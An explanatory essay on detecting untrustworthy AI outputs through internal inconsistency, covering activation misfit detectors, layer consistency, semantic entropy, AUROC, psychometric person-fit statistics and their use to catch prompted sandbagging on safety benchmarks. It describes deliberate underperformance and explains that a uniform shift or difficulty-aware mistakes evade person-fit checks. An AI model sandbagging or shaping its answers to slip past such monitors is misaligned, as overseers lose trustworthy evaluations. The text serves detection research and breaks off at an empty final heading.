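# Detecting when an AI operates outside its competence from internal inconsistency

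## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. One way to catch such answers is to check whether the network's internal activity fits its answer. For example, suppose an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, labels a photograph "dog". To reach that label, the network processed the photograph through many layers, each of which produced a long list of numbers called activations. The developers can record the activations that the dog photographs from the network's training produce. If the new photograph's activations are unlike any in that record, the label is suspect, however high its probability. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, use this example to explain their detector, which looks for a mismatch between a prediction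 and the activations that led to it.

The general hypothesis is that activations that are improbable given the output are a sign that the output is untrustworthy. A detector uses a reference set of ordinary cases to estimate $p(a \mid y)$, the probability of activations like $a$ among cases with output $y$. A low probability means high misfit. The hypothesis predicts that, among photographs a model labels "dog", those with high misfit are mislabeled more often than those with low misfit. Inner layers are usually too large for a detector to estimate this probability in full, so working detectors use a stand-in, such as the distance from the average activations for "dog".

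The condition on $y$ matters because activations typical of cats are common in a network that often processes cats, but very unusual when the label is "dog". A detector that checked only whether activations were rare overall would miss this case and would keep flagging any rare class.

The hypothesis is also of little practical use unless misfit separates good outputs from bad ones even when the network reports equal confidence in them. If misfit appeared only where confidence was low, there would be no need to examine the network's internals. Testing specialists have long asked a similar question about people, using person-fit statistics to find test-takers whose pattern of right and wrong answers is improbable for their score.

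### Layers, hidden states and confidence

Most language models are transformers. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe how these models process text in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. Then $L$ blocks, or layers, update the vectors in turn, each adding to the previous one's output. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is a hidden state, written $h^{\ell}$ for layer $\ell$. All hidden states have the same length $d$, so vectors from different layers can be compared.

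At the end an output step converts the last hidden state, $h^L$, into one raw score for every token that could come next. Image classifiers finish in the same way, with one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives raw scores of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The softmax confidence is the highest probability, here 0.936.

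In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this number as a simple score for spotting both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that it is misleading when viewed in isolation. Part of the reason is that softmax only compares the classes with each other. It has no option for "none of these", so a classifier whose only classes are dog, cat and truck must divide a total probability of 1 among them even when given a picture of a teapot.

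### Three comparisons under one name

The phrase "internal inconsistency" covers at least three comparisons. The main subject here is the one in the dog example, which compares activations with output. It needs a reference set because a single run of the network doesn't show which activations are usual for the output "dog". For a language model, someone also has to decide which outputs count as the same, such as every answer "B" on a multiple-choice test or every "yes".

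Another comparison sets one layer against another within a single run. Xie and colleagues apply the model's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique that goes by the name of logit lens. This gives the answer that would have come out if the computation had stopped there. Their measure is the share of earlier layers whose answer $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ matches the final one:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

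If 24 of the first 31 layers in a 32-layer model decode to the final answer "true", consistency is 24/31, or 0.77. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) compares the hidden states without decoding them, measuring how dissimilar they are either between neighbouring middle layers or between each middle layer and the last layer.

Some disagreement between layers is normal. According to *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), which summarises earlier work, early layers gather up the pieces of the text, middle layers build abstract features and late layers refine a prediction. An early layer may therefore hold no settled answer. A late switch from "false" to "true" might be usual for a certain kind of question, so layers can disagree without any misfit between activations and output. A misfit can also occur when the layers agree. For example, every layer of a classifier might decode to "dog" while the activations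 resemble those of no dog in the reference set.

A third comparison does not look inside the network. Someone puts the same question to a language model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and checks whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy puts a number on this. The reason for working with meanings is that a model can assign high probability to each word of an answer and still give answers that differ in substance from one attempt to the next. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the calculation: group the answers by meaning, let $q_c$ be the share of answers in group $c$, and compute

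$$H = -\sum_{c} q_c \log_2 q_c$$

If five answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If all five differ, it is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.72 bits. A model can repeat the same mistake five times, so consistency can be high even when the model is confidently wrong, as *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

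The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) apply "internal consistency" to whole responses, choices between tokens and hidden states. Xie and colleagues use the term only for the fraction of layers that match the final answer.

### What a flag might indicate

When a detector flags an answer, the network may simply have made an error on a familiar kind of input. Liang and colleagues give the example of a language model that answered an ordinary question by saying that 1.11 is bigger than 1.9.

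Or the input may be out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind absent from the model's training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate two cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. If a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane, none of its labels is right. If it was trained only on photographs and receives a cartoon of a cat, the input is still out-of-distribution, but a right label exists and the classifier may well produce it.

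The task may also be beyond the model's ability. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, define the boundary of that ability as the line between the questions a model eventually solves and those it does not, under a fixed test set-up. A single attempt is a poor guide to this boundary because guesses sometimes succeed. A small model might pick the right answer to a five-option olympiad geometry problem about a fifth of the time without being able to solve it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the probability that a model succeeds on a question. The task is out of reach when this probability is near zero, and the model has a stable capability when it is above a chosen threshold. Anything in between is a transitional state. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, stress that problems with no solution are a separate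 matter. They build mazes in which an obstacle blocks every route, and failing to find a way through such a maze does not indicate weak ability.

The last possibility is deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term strategic deception for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, and distinguishes it from being incorrect and from hallucinating. Its examples include a poker player's bluff and sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test on purpose, for instance because it reasons that a poor result makes its deployment more likely. Similarly, the rules for labelling model outputs in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) don't count an ordinary factual error as deception. They also don't accept a contradiction alone as enough evidence of deception, since a typo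 or a mix-up of option labels could produce one. Under that rule, a detector that finds only inconsistencies can't establish that a model is being deceptive.

These conditions need not coincide, as a few cases show.

| Case | Answer right? | Familiar input? | Within ability? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a cat gets the label "dog" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cartoon dog gets the label "dog" from a network that trained on photographs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
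| An aeroplane gets the label "dog" | No | No | No | No |
| A lucky guess on a geometry problem | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A deliberate wrong answer to an easy sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cartoon and the lucky guess are difficult cases for the hypothesis because the answer is right even though the activations could easily be odd. Flagging either case would be a mistake if the detector is meant to filter out wrong answers, but flagging the lucky guess would be useful for finding out whether the model can do geometry.

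Li and colleagues raise a related objection to existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Some of these detectors test whether activations lie far from those seen in training, and others test whether the network's probabilities clearly favour one label. Neither test establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that a network learns only the features its task rewards. A network trained to tell trucks from cars has no reason to learn what sets a dog apart from both, so it may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share the features it uses to recognise trucks. In the worst case, the dog produces the same kind of activations as an ordinary truck, so a detector can't find any mismatch in them.

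One response is to replace the single score with two, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to judge whether the input is familiar enough to accept and the other to judge whether to trust the label. Its motivating example is a fire detector that must not mistake fog for smoke.

### Probes, alarms and AUROC

A misfit detector can learn from ordinary cases alone. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property, such as correctness, from activations. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, use a logistic regression on the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

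$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to answers already labeled "correct" or "incorrect". Their opening example is the claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney, which a model can produce as fluently as a true one. The probe has to use the hidden state to tell the two apart.

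A probe can work without any inconsistency between activations and output. Zhang and colleagues apply their probe at the last token of the question, before the model has produced an answer for the activations to contradict. A successful probe therefore shows only that activations carry information about failure, which is a weaker claim than the misfit hypothesis.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. A flag is a true alarm if the output is bad and a false alarm if it is good. A bad output that isn't flagged is a miss. For the fire detector, a false alarm is fog that sets it off, and a miss is a fire that doesn't. Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also causes more false alarms.

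Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a detector without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from a machine-learning course, more usefully describes the area as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Researchers choose which cases count as positive, and in failure detection these are normally the wrong answers.

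The formula in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* computes AUROC by comparing every positive case with every negative case. Each pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average over all pairs. Suppose three wrong answers, the positives here, have misfit scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers have 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right answers, which gives 4 points. The one at 0.6 scores higher than three of them, for 3 points, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two and ties with another, for 2.5. The total is 9.5 over 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.79. With the threshold at 0.5, this detector flags two of the three wrong answers and one of the four right ones.

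AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. If the same detector, which flags two thirds of wrong answers and one quarter of correct ones, is applied to 10,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, it raises about 67 true alarms and 2,475 false ones. Fewer than 3 in every 100 flagged answers are actually wrong.

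## Person fit: answers that do not match the score

Suppose Ana and Ben both score 20 out of 40 on a test. Ana got most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong, so her score is probably a fair summary of what she can do. Ben missed half of the easy questions but got half of the hardest ones right, which makes his score hard to interpret. He may have copied from a neighbour, seen some of the questions beforehand or guessed his way through. He may also be a strong student who was careless with the easy questions, in which case his score understates his ability.

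Testing specialists look beyond the total score because of test-takers like Ben. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes person fit as one of five statistical approaches to detecting fraud in educational tests. Researchers also use it to find people who fill in surveys carelessly and to help clinicians spot patients with unusual questionnaire answers.

Person-fit statistics measure how unusual a pattern of answers is given the score, much as the detector in the dog example measures how unusual activations are given the label. Wrong answers to easy questions are ordinary for someone with a low score but surprising for someone with a high one.

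### Ordered patterns and item response theory

In the simplest standard for a consistent pattern, a person answers every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and gets every harder question wrong. Testers call this a Guttman pattern, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. If a test has four questions, arranged from easiest to hardest, and 1 stands for a right answer, the Guttman patterns are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, exactly one for each score. A Guttman error is a pair of questions in which the person missed the easier one but got the harder one right. The pattern 1010 contains one such pair, and 0011 contains four.

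Few people produce perfect order on a long test, because good students slip and weak students make lucky guesses. Testers therefore need to know how much disorder to expect. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. In the Rasch model, the simplest of these, the chance that a person of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly is

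$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta - b_i}}$$

where $b_i$ is the difficulty of the question. Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal the chance is 0.5, and someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a chance of 0.73.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_i$, which sets how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger people:

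$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{e^{a_i(\theta - b_i)}}{1 + e^{a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

With $a_i = 2$, a person one unit above the difficulty has a 0.88 chance of answering correctly, and a person one unit below has a 0.12 chance. With $a_i = 0.5$, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so the answer is much weaker evidence of ability. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success, since someone who knows nothing can still guess correctly on a multiple-choice test.

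Testers usually first estimate the questions' properties from many people's answers. They then estimate each person's ability, often by choosing the value of $\theta$ that makes that person's answers most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, written $\hat\theta$). Under the Rasch model, $\hat\theta$ is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, so Ana and Ben get the same estimate despite their different patterns. Under the two-parameter model their estimates could differ, because questions with high discrimination count for more.

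### Calculating $l_z$

The most widely used person-fit statistic is probably $l_z$, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It measures how probable a person's answers are, compared with what the IRT model predicts for someone of that ability.

Suppose Ana and Ben now take a test of four questions with difficulties of −2.20, −0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. A person of ability 0 would answer them correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 2, so anyone who scores 2 has an estimated ability of 0. Ana gets only the two easiest questions right (1100), and Ben gets only the two hardest right (0011).

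IRT models assume that, for a person of given ability, the answer to one question does not affect the answer to another. The probability of a pattern is then the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. For Ana this is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.397. For Ben it is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.0009. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

$$l = \sum_i \left[ x_i \ln P_i + (1 - x_i) \ln (1 - P_i) \right]$$

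Here $x_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ana's log-likelihood is −0.92 and Ben's is −7.01.

These values mean little by themselves, since any pattern becomes less probable as a test gets longer. The next step is to work out the average log-likelihood of people who have this ability and fit the model:

$$E(l) = \sum_i \left[ P_i \ln P_i + (1 - P_i) \ln (1 - P_i) \right]$$

For the four questions this is −1.87. Even people who fit the model vary around that average, with variance

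$$\text{Var}(l) = \sum_i P_i (1 - P_i) \left[ \ln \frac{P_i}{1 - P_i} \right]^2$$

which here is 1.17, a standard deviation of 1.08. Finally, $l_z$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(l)}}$$

Ana's $l_z$ is (−0.92 + 1.87) / 1.08, or about +0.88. Ben's is about −4.75. There are six ways to score 2 on this test:

| Pattern | Guttman errors | Probability at ability 0 | $l_z$ |
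|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 (Ana) | 0 | 0.3969 | 0.88 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0.0729 | −0.69 |
| 1001 | 2 | 0.0189 | −1.94 |
| 0110 | 2 | 0.0189 | −1.94 |
| 0101 | 3 | 0.0049 | −3.19 |
| 0011 (Ben) | 4 | 0.0009 | −4.75 |

*Lz*, a short note on a website about Rasch measurement, gives the rule of thumb that $l_z$ values below −2 may indicate poor fit and values above +2 may indicate a pattern more orderly than the model predicts. Rules like this treat $l_z$ as normally distributed among people who fit the model. In that case 5% of them would fall below −1.645 and 1% below −2.33.

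Four questions are far too few for $l_z$ to follow a normal distribution closely. They allow only 16 patterns, and no pattern in the example has an $l_z$ above 0.88. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value as low as Ben's is about one in a million, whereas under the Rasch model the chance of his pattern is about one in 1,100. Among people of ability 0 who fit the model perfectly, a cutoff of −2.33 would flag 2.6% instead of the 1% expected under a normal distribution.

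The numerator of $l_z$ can also take a simpler form, which shows how much each question counts:

$$l - E(l) = \sum_i (x_i - P_i)\, w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln \frac{P_i}{1 - P_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is zero when the chance of success is 0.5, so the answer to a question exactly at the person's level has no effect on the numerator. *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* (Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a question that a person has a 52% chance of answering correctly. A right answer raises $l_z$ by about 0.02, so a long run of right answers to such questions would never look suspicious.

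### Other measures of misfit

Infit and outfit, which are common in work with the Rasch model, start from the squared difference between each answer and its expected value. Outfit divides each squared difference by its variance, $P_i(1-P_i)$, and averages the results. Infit divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of the variances, so questions near the person's level count for more. Both should be about 1 for someone who fits the model. Ana's outfit is 0.27 and her infit is 0.33, while Ben's are 5.67 and 4.33. The two measures can diverge on a longer test because one lucky answer to a question with a 2% chance of success adds almost 1 to the outfit of a 50-question test but makes little difference to infit.

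The statistic U3 needs no IRT model. It replaces the model's success chances with $\pi_i$, the share of the whole group that answered question $i$ correctly. Let $S$ be the sum of $\ln(\pi_i/(1-\pi_i))$ over the questions a person got right. Then

$$U3 = \frac{S_{\text{Guttman}} - S}{S_{\text{Guttman}} - S_{\text{reversed}}}$$

where the other two sums are for the perfectly ordered and perfectly reversed patterns with the same score. U3 is 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben if the group's shares are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.28 for the pattern 1010. The drawback is that the group itself may contain cheats. If many people saw a hard question in advance, a large share will get it right, and the question will seem easy. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier research in which U3's detection rate did depend on the percentage of misfitting people in the group.

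A person response function is a curve showing how one person's chance of success changes with question difficulty. To draw a rough one, a tester could sort 60 questions into easy, medium and hard groups of 20 and plot the person's success rate in each. The curve should fall as the questions get harder. A flat curve suggests guessing, and a dip among the easy questions suggests carelessness. Unlike a single number, the curve can therefore show where a pattern goes wrong. It seems to be less good at detecting odd patterns, since $l_z$ did better in most cases in a 1998 comparison by Nering and Meijer, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise.

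### Correcting for an estimated ability

The formula for $l_z$ treats a person's ability as known, but testers usually estimate it from the same answers whose fit they want to judge. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes those answers most probable, so the answers tend to look more ordinary than they would at the person's true ability.

As a result, the variance of $l_z$ among people who fit the model is less than 1, the variance of a standard normal distribution. Reise (1995), in *Scoring method and the detection of person misfit*, found variances well below 1 under several conditions in simulations based on personality scales. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, show that the variance stays below 1 even on a test with 500 questions.

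On short tests, the distribution of $l_z$ also has a long tail of low values. This tail produces too many flags, while the reduced variance produces too few. Which effect is larger depends partly on how strict the cutoff is, and strict cutoffs are more likely to give too many false alarms.

Tom Snijders published a correction for the reduced variance in 2001. The corrected statistic, $l_z^*$, does approach a standard normal distribution as tests get longer. His formula needs several auxiliary functions that depend on how the tester estimated ability. Sinharay reaches the same result for long tests more directly, in a paper he corrected in October 2026 after finding an error in the journal version.

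His derivation starts with the numerator of $l_z$, $W(\theta) = \sum_i (x_i - P_i) w_i$, and asks how it changes when the estimate $\hat\theta$ replaces the true ability $\theta$. On a long test the error in the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\theta - \theta \approx \frac{l'(\theta)}{I(\theta)}$$

where $l'(\theta)$ is the slope of the log-likelihood and $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the test determines ability. Both the error and the numerator depend on the same answers, so they move together, and part of the variation in the numerator cancels out. Its variance becomes

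$$\text{Var}\big(W(\hat\theta)\big) \approx \sum_i w_i^2 P_i (1 - P_i) \; - \; \text{Var}(\hat\theta) \Big( \sum_i P_i' w_i \Big)^2$$

Here $P_i'$ is the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability. The first sum is the variance that $l_z$ uses. The second term is a square times a variance, so subtracting it cannot increase the result. To get $l_z^*$, the tester divides $W(\hat\theta)$ by the square root of this smaller variance.

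The correction changes nothing for Ana and Ben, because their four questions lie symmetrically around ability 0 and the terms of $\sum_i P_i' w_i$ cancel. It does matter for a person who has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of answering four questions correctly and misses only the easiest. Her $l_z$ is −1.33, which is unremarkable. Under the Rasch model the correction reduces the variance from 0.93 to 0.24, so her $l_z^*$ is −2.61. Four questions are too few to interpret that value reliably. The variance falls because a score of 3 allows only four patterns, and their probabilities differ much less than those of all 16 patterns do.

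Sinharay also argues that the adjustment to the mean in Snijders's formula is unnecessary, even though textbooks and software packages have adopted it. To test this, he simulated 1,000 data sets for each test length, each with 1,000 people who fit the model, and set the cutoff to flag 1% of them. When ability was estimated by weighted likelihood, $l_z^*$ flagged 1.6% of people on 12-question tests with the adjustment and 1.2% without it. On 72-question tests, it flagged 1.3% and 1.1%. With maximum likelihood the adjustment is zero, and false alarms on the 12-question tests were still too common, at 1.7%.

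That leaves the long tail on short tests. Gorney and colleagues propose several ways to correct for it, one of which is

$$l^*_{z,\text{corrected}} = l_z^* - \frac{\gamma \left[ (l_z^*)^2 - 1 \right]}{12}$$

where $\gamma$ is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For example, if $\gamma$ is −0.6, an $l_z^*$ of −2.5 becomes −2.24 and no longer passes the 1% cutoff. They recommend this version whenever the intended false alarm rate is below 10%.

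### How many odd patterns the statistics catch

Gorney and colleagues simulated a million answer patterns each for tests of 12, 36 and 72 questions. Ninety percent of the simulated people fit the three-parameter model. The rest either guessed on the easiest questions, with a 20% chance of answering correctly, or had seen the hardest ones beforehand, with a 90% chance. This affected either a sixth or a third of the questions. The table gives the percentage of these misfitting people whom each statistic flagged at a 5% cutoff. Each cell lists the result for $l_z$ first, then for $l_z^*$ with the skewness correction above.

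| Behaviour | Share of questions | 12 questions | 36 questions | 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on the easiest | One sixth | 23.3 / 31.8 | 57.5 / 63.5 | 77.2 / 81.8 |
| Guessing on the easiest | One third | 31.4 / 37.9 | 61.3 / 69.2 | 76.2 / 84.0 |
| Prior access to the hardest | One sixth | 12.8 / 21.1 | 32.5 / 48.8 | 54.9 / 74.9 |
| Prior access to the hardest | One third | 23.9 / 40.1 | 47.6 / 73.1 | 64.7 / 88.8 |

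Detection depends heavily on test length. On a 12-question test, neither statistic flagged even half of the people in any group. With a stricter 1% cutoff, $l_z$ flagged only 4.1% of those who had seen two of the 12 questions in advance, and the corrected statistic flagged 5.3%.

Guessing on easy questions was mostly easier to detect than having seen hard ones in advance, at least with $l_z$. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a strong student's chance of missing a very easy question can be close to zero, but anyone has some chance of guessing a hard one correctly, so an unexpected right answer is never as improbable as an unexpected wrong one can be.

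Gorney and colleagues tested the statistics under favourable conditions. They confined the odd behaviour to the easiest or hardest questions, where it distorts the score most, and assumed that the properties of the questions were known exactly.

Armstrong and colleagues spread the changes at random over a 121-question test and compared detection using each person's true ability with detection using their estimated ability. In one condition they picked 18 questions and replaced the answers with ones that had only a 20% chance of being right. For people of ability 0, this changed about 10 answers. With a 5% cutoff, $l_z$ caught 83.9% of these people when it used their true ability but only 52.8% when it used the estimate. When they picked 36 questions, detection was 99.8% with true ability and 83.1% with the estimate.

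This happens because the wrong answers lower the ability estimate, and a person who seems less able is expected to make more mistakes. Part of the drop comes from the cutoffs, which the researchers set using true abilities. False alarms for the same group also fell, from 5.1% to 3.5%.

Using estimated ability instead of true ability does not always reduce detection. In another condition, Armstrong and colleagues marked all the selected answers as right. With 18 answers selected and people of ability 0, detection was 20.6% with true ability and 28.4% with estimated ability. The extra right answers raised the estimate, which made the person's genuine mistakes on easy questions look strange.

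One remedy is to use an ability estimate that odd answers affect less. Reise got the best detection with the biweight estimate, which gives less weight to questions far above or below the person's level. Armstrong and colleagues suggest removing suspicious answers before estimating ability.

A better estimate of ability doesn't make $l_z$ useful on a test whose questions are all easy. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a test with difficulties between −2.7 and −1, and marked 36 answers as right for people of ability −1. Even with the true ability, $l_z$ flagged only 0.07% of them, compared with about 5% of people with unaltered answers. The model predicts right answers to easy questions, so the altered answers fit it better than the unaltered ones did. For $l_z$ to be useful, the questions need to cover the range of abilities in the group.

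Detection was also weaker on a real exam. Gorney and colleagues analysed the results of 1,644 people who took a licensing exam with 170 scored questions. The testing programme had investigated and concluded that 61 of the questions were compromised and that 48 people had probably cheated. With a 1% cutoff, $l_z$ flagged 8 of the 48 and $l_z^*$ flagged 13. The skewness-corrected version flagged the same 13, plus about 184 (11.5%) of the other 1,596 people. So only about one in 15 of the people it flagged was a suspected cheat.

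Gorney and colleagues point out that some of the other 184 may have cheated without the programme noticing, or behaved oddly in some other way. The Rasch model may also describe this exam imperfectly, which would make honest people look unusual. The simulations can't show whether it does, because their answers are generated from the model itself.

### Unexplained flags and even shifts

A low $l_z$ can have several causes, and the statistic cannot distinguish between them. Ben could have seen the hard questions in advance and rushed the easy ones, studied an advanced textbook and skipped the basics, or filled in his answer sheet one row out of place. Methods that target one specific behaviour, such as prior access to a known set of leaked questions, may detect it better than a general measure of misfit. Sinharay advises testers to combine person-fit statistics with other information, such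 as seating charts, video recordings and follow-up interviews, and not to treat a flag as proof of fraud.

Person-fit statistics also miss anyone who lowers their performance evenly. Suppose Ana, whose ability is 0, deliberately answers as someone of ability −1.35 would. Her chances of answering the four questions correctly drop from 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.70, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. Her expected score falls from 2 to 1.2, but she still does best on the easiest question and worst on the hardest. Her most likely pattern is 1000, which is a perfect Guttman pattern.

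A person of ability $\theta$ who lowers their performance by $\delta$ on the ability scale answers question $i$ correctly with probability $P_i(\theta - \delta)$, which is also the model's prediction for an honest person of ability $\theta - \delta$. The two people produce every pattern of right and wrong answers to these questions with the same probability, so no statistic that uses only that pattern can tell them apart. A longer test or a better correction would not help, and the same would be true of a language model that sandbagged in this way.

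Spoiling answers at random, by contrast, would often show up as misfit on a long test with a wide range of difficulties. If Ana deliberately gave wrong answers to a third of the questions, regardless of difficulty, she would miss many very easy ones while still getting some harder ones right. To avoid misfit, she would have to know roughly how hard each question was and choose her mistakes accordingly.

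An even shift can also raise a score. If Ben sends a more able friend to take the whole exam in his place, the answers will fit the friend's ability, so their pattern will look normal. An identity check could expose the switch, and a much lower score on an earlier test would raise suspicion.

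## Language models as test-takers: person fit on benchmark answers

Person-fit statistics apply to language models with little change, with the model as the test-taker and a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI systems, as the exam. Researchers use many models' answers to the same prompts to estimate how hard each prompt is, then check whether one model's passes and failures are improbable for its score. An outside auditor can run this check using only the answers, without access to the model's activations.

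### Sandbagging on a safety benchmark

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. These test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look harmful, and tell the truth. An answer is "right" if it earns credit on the benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the right answer is a refusal, so a model's "ability" is its tendency to refuse them, and a "difficult" prompt is one that few models refuse.

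The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark. With 5,067 usable prompts and fewer than 200 test-takers, an ordinary fit is unstable. If a prompt splits the models perfectly, so that every stricter model passes and every laxer one fails, a higher discrimination always improves the fit and the estimate grows without limit. They therefore regularised the fit with prior distributions that penalise extreme values. To check the result, they fitted the IRT model separately to two halves of the test-takers and took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. On HarmBench, these prompts kept 38% of their discrimination in the other half without the priors and 76% with them.

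Fitting each benchmark separately also matters for person fit. Models that score high on HarmBench tend to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. If one ability scale covered both, this ordinary trade-off would look like misfit.

To create known cases of sandbagging, the researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. Sandbagging here raises the score because it makes a model look safer than it is. The instruction applied to every prompt (uniform), only to the kind of harm that the model was worst at refusing (targeted), or only to prompts containing a trigger phrase (triggered). It came in plain, persona and incentive wordings.

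The auditor in this experiment knows the properties of the 196 HarmBench prompts but has no honest answers from the suspect model. The auditor flags a run when its $l_z$ is −0.87 or lower, a cutoff chosen to flag the lowest 10% of 171 ordinary models, or about 17 of them. A standard normal distribution would put the cutoff at −1.28, but $l_z$ does not follow that distribution when ability is estimated, so taking the cutoff from real models is sensible.

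| Where the instruction applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest harm category (targeted) | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase (triggered) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every prompt (uniform) | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Targeted sandbagging stands out because it produces the same pattern as Ben's answers on the four-question test. Suppose a model usually refuses requests about weapons but complies with many about fraud. Under the targeted instruction, it refuses every fraud request, including some that few models refuse, but still complies with a few weapons requests that nearly all models refuse.

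Uniform caution is an even shift like Ana's, so it leaves little misfit. With the plain and persona wordings, $l_z$ flagged 18% and 20% of uniform runs, not far above the 10% it flags among ordinary models. It flagged more of the runs with the incentive wording, perhaps because models followed that wording unevenly. These rates are rough, since each scope had only about 30 runs. If the runs are independent, 28 flags out of 31 is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 97%.

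To catch uniform sandbagging, the auditor needs a past ability estimate for the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from a 40-prompt test and flagged any change large enough for a test of that length to detect reliably. Uniform sandbagging raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, while targeted and triggered sandbagging raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison caught 84% of uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that $l_z$ had missed. Together, the comparison and $l_z$ caught 94% to 97% of runs in each scope, but an auditor who uses both also gets the false alarms of both.

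The comparison works only if the past estimate reflects the model's actual ability. A model that answered just as cautiously in the earlier test would show no change. A change can also have a benign cause, such as a company replacing the model without changing its name. In the same study, one service's answers to a third of the prompts in TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, scored differently from those it had given two months earlier.

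The larger limitation is that a prompt told these models to sandbag. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that such models may be easier to catch than scheming ones that vary their answers more cleverly, and they did not test any model trained to evade detection. Their abstract claims only to detect "naive sandbagging". Like Ana, a model that knew roughly how difficult each prompt was could avoid misfit.

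Sandbagging can also show up in the positions of the options a model chooses. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which Llama-3-8B, a small language model, was told to sandbag on a multiple-choice test. Its answers clustered on certain option positions, whereas its honest answers were spread almost evenly. Shuffling the options shows whether such clustering depends on the options' positions or their content. A more capable model could avoid the clustering by imitating the spread of honest answers.

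### Weak models that answer very hard questions

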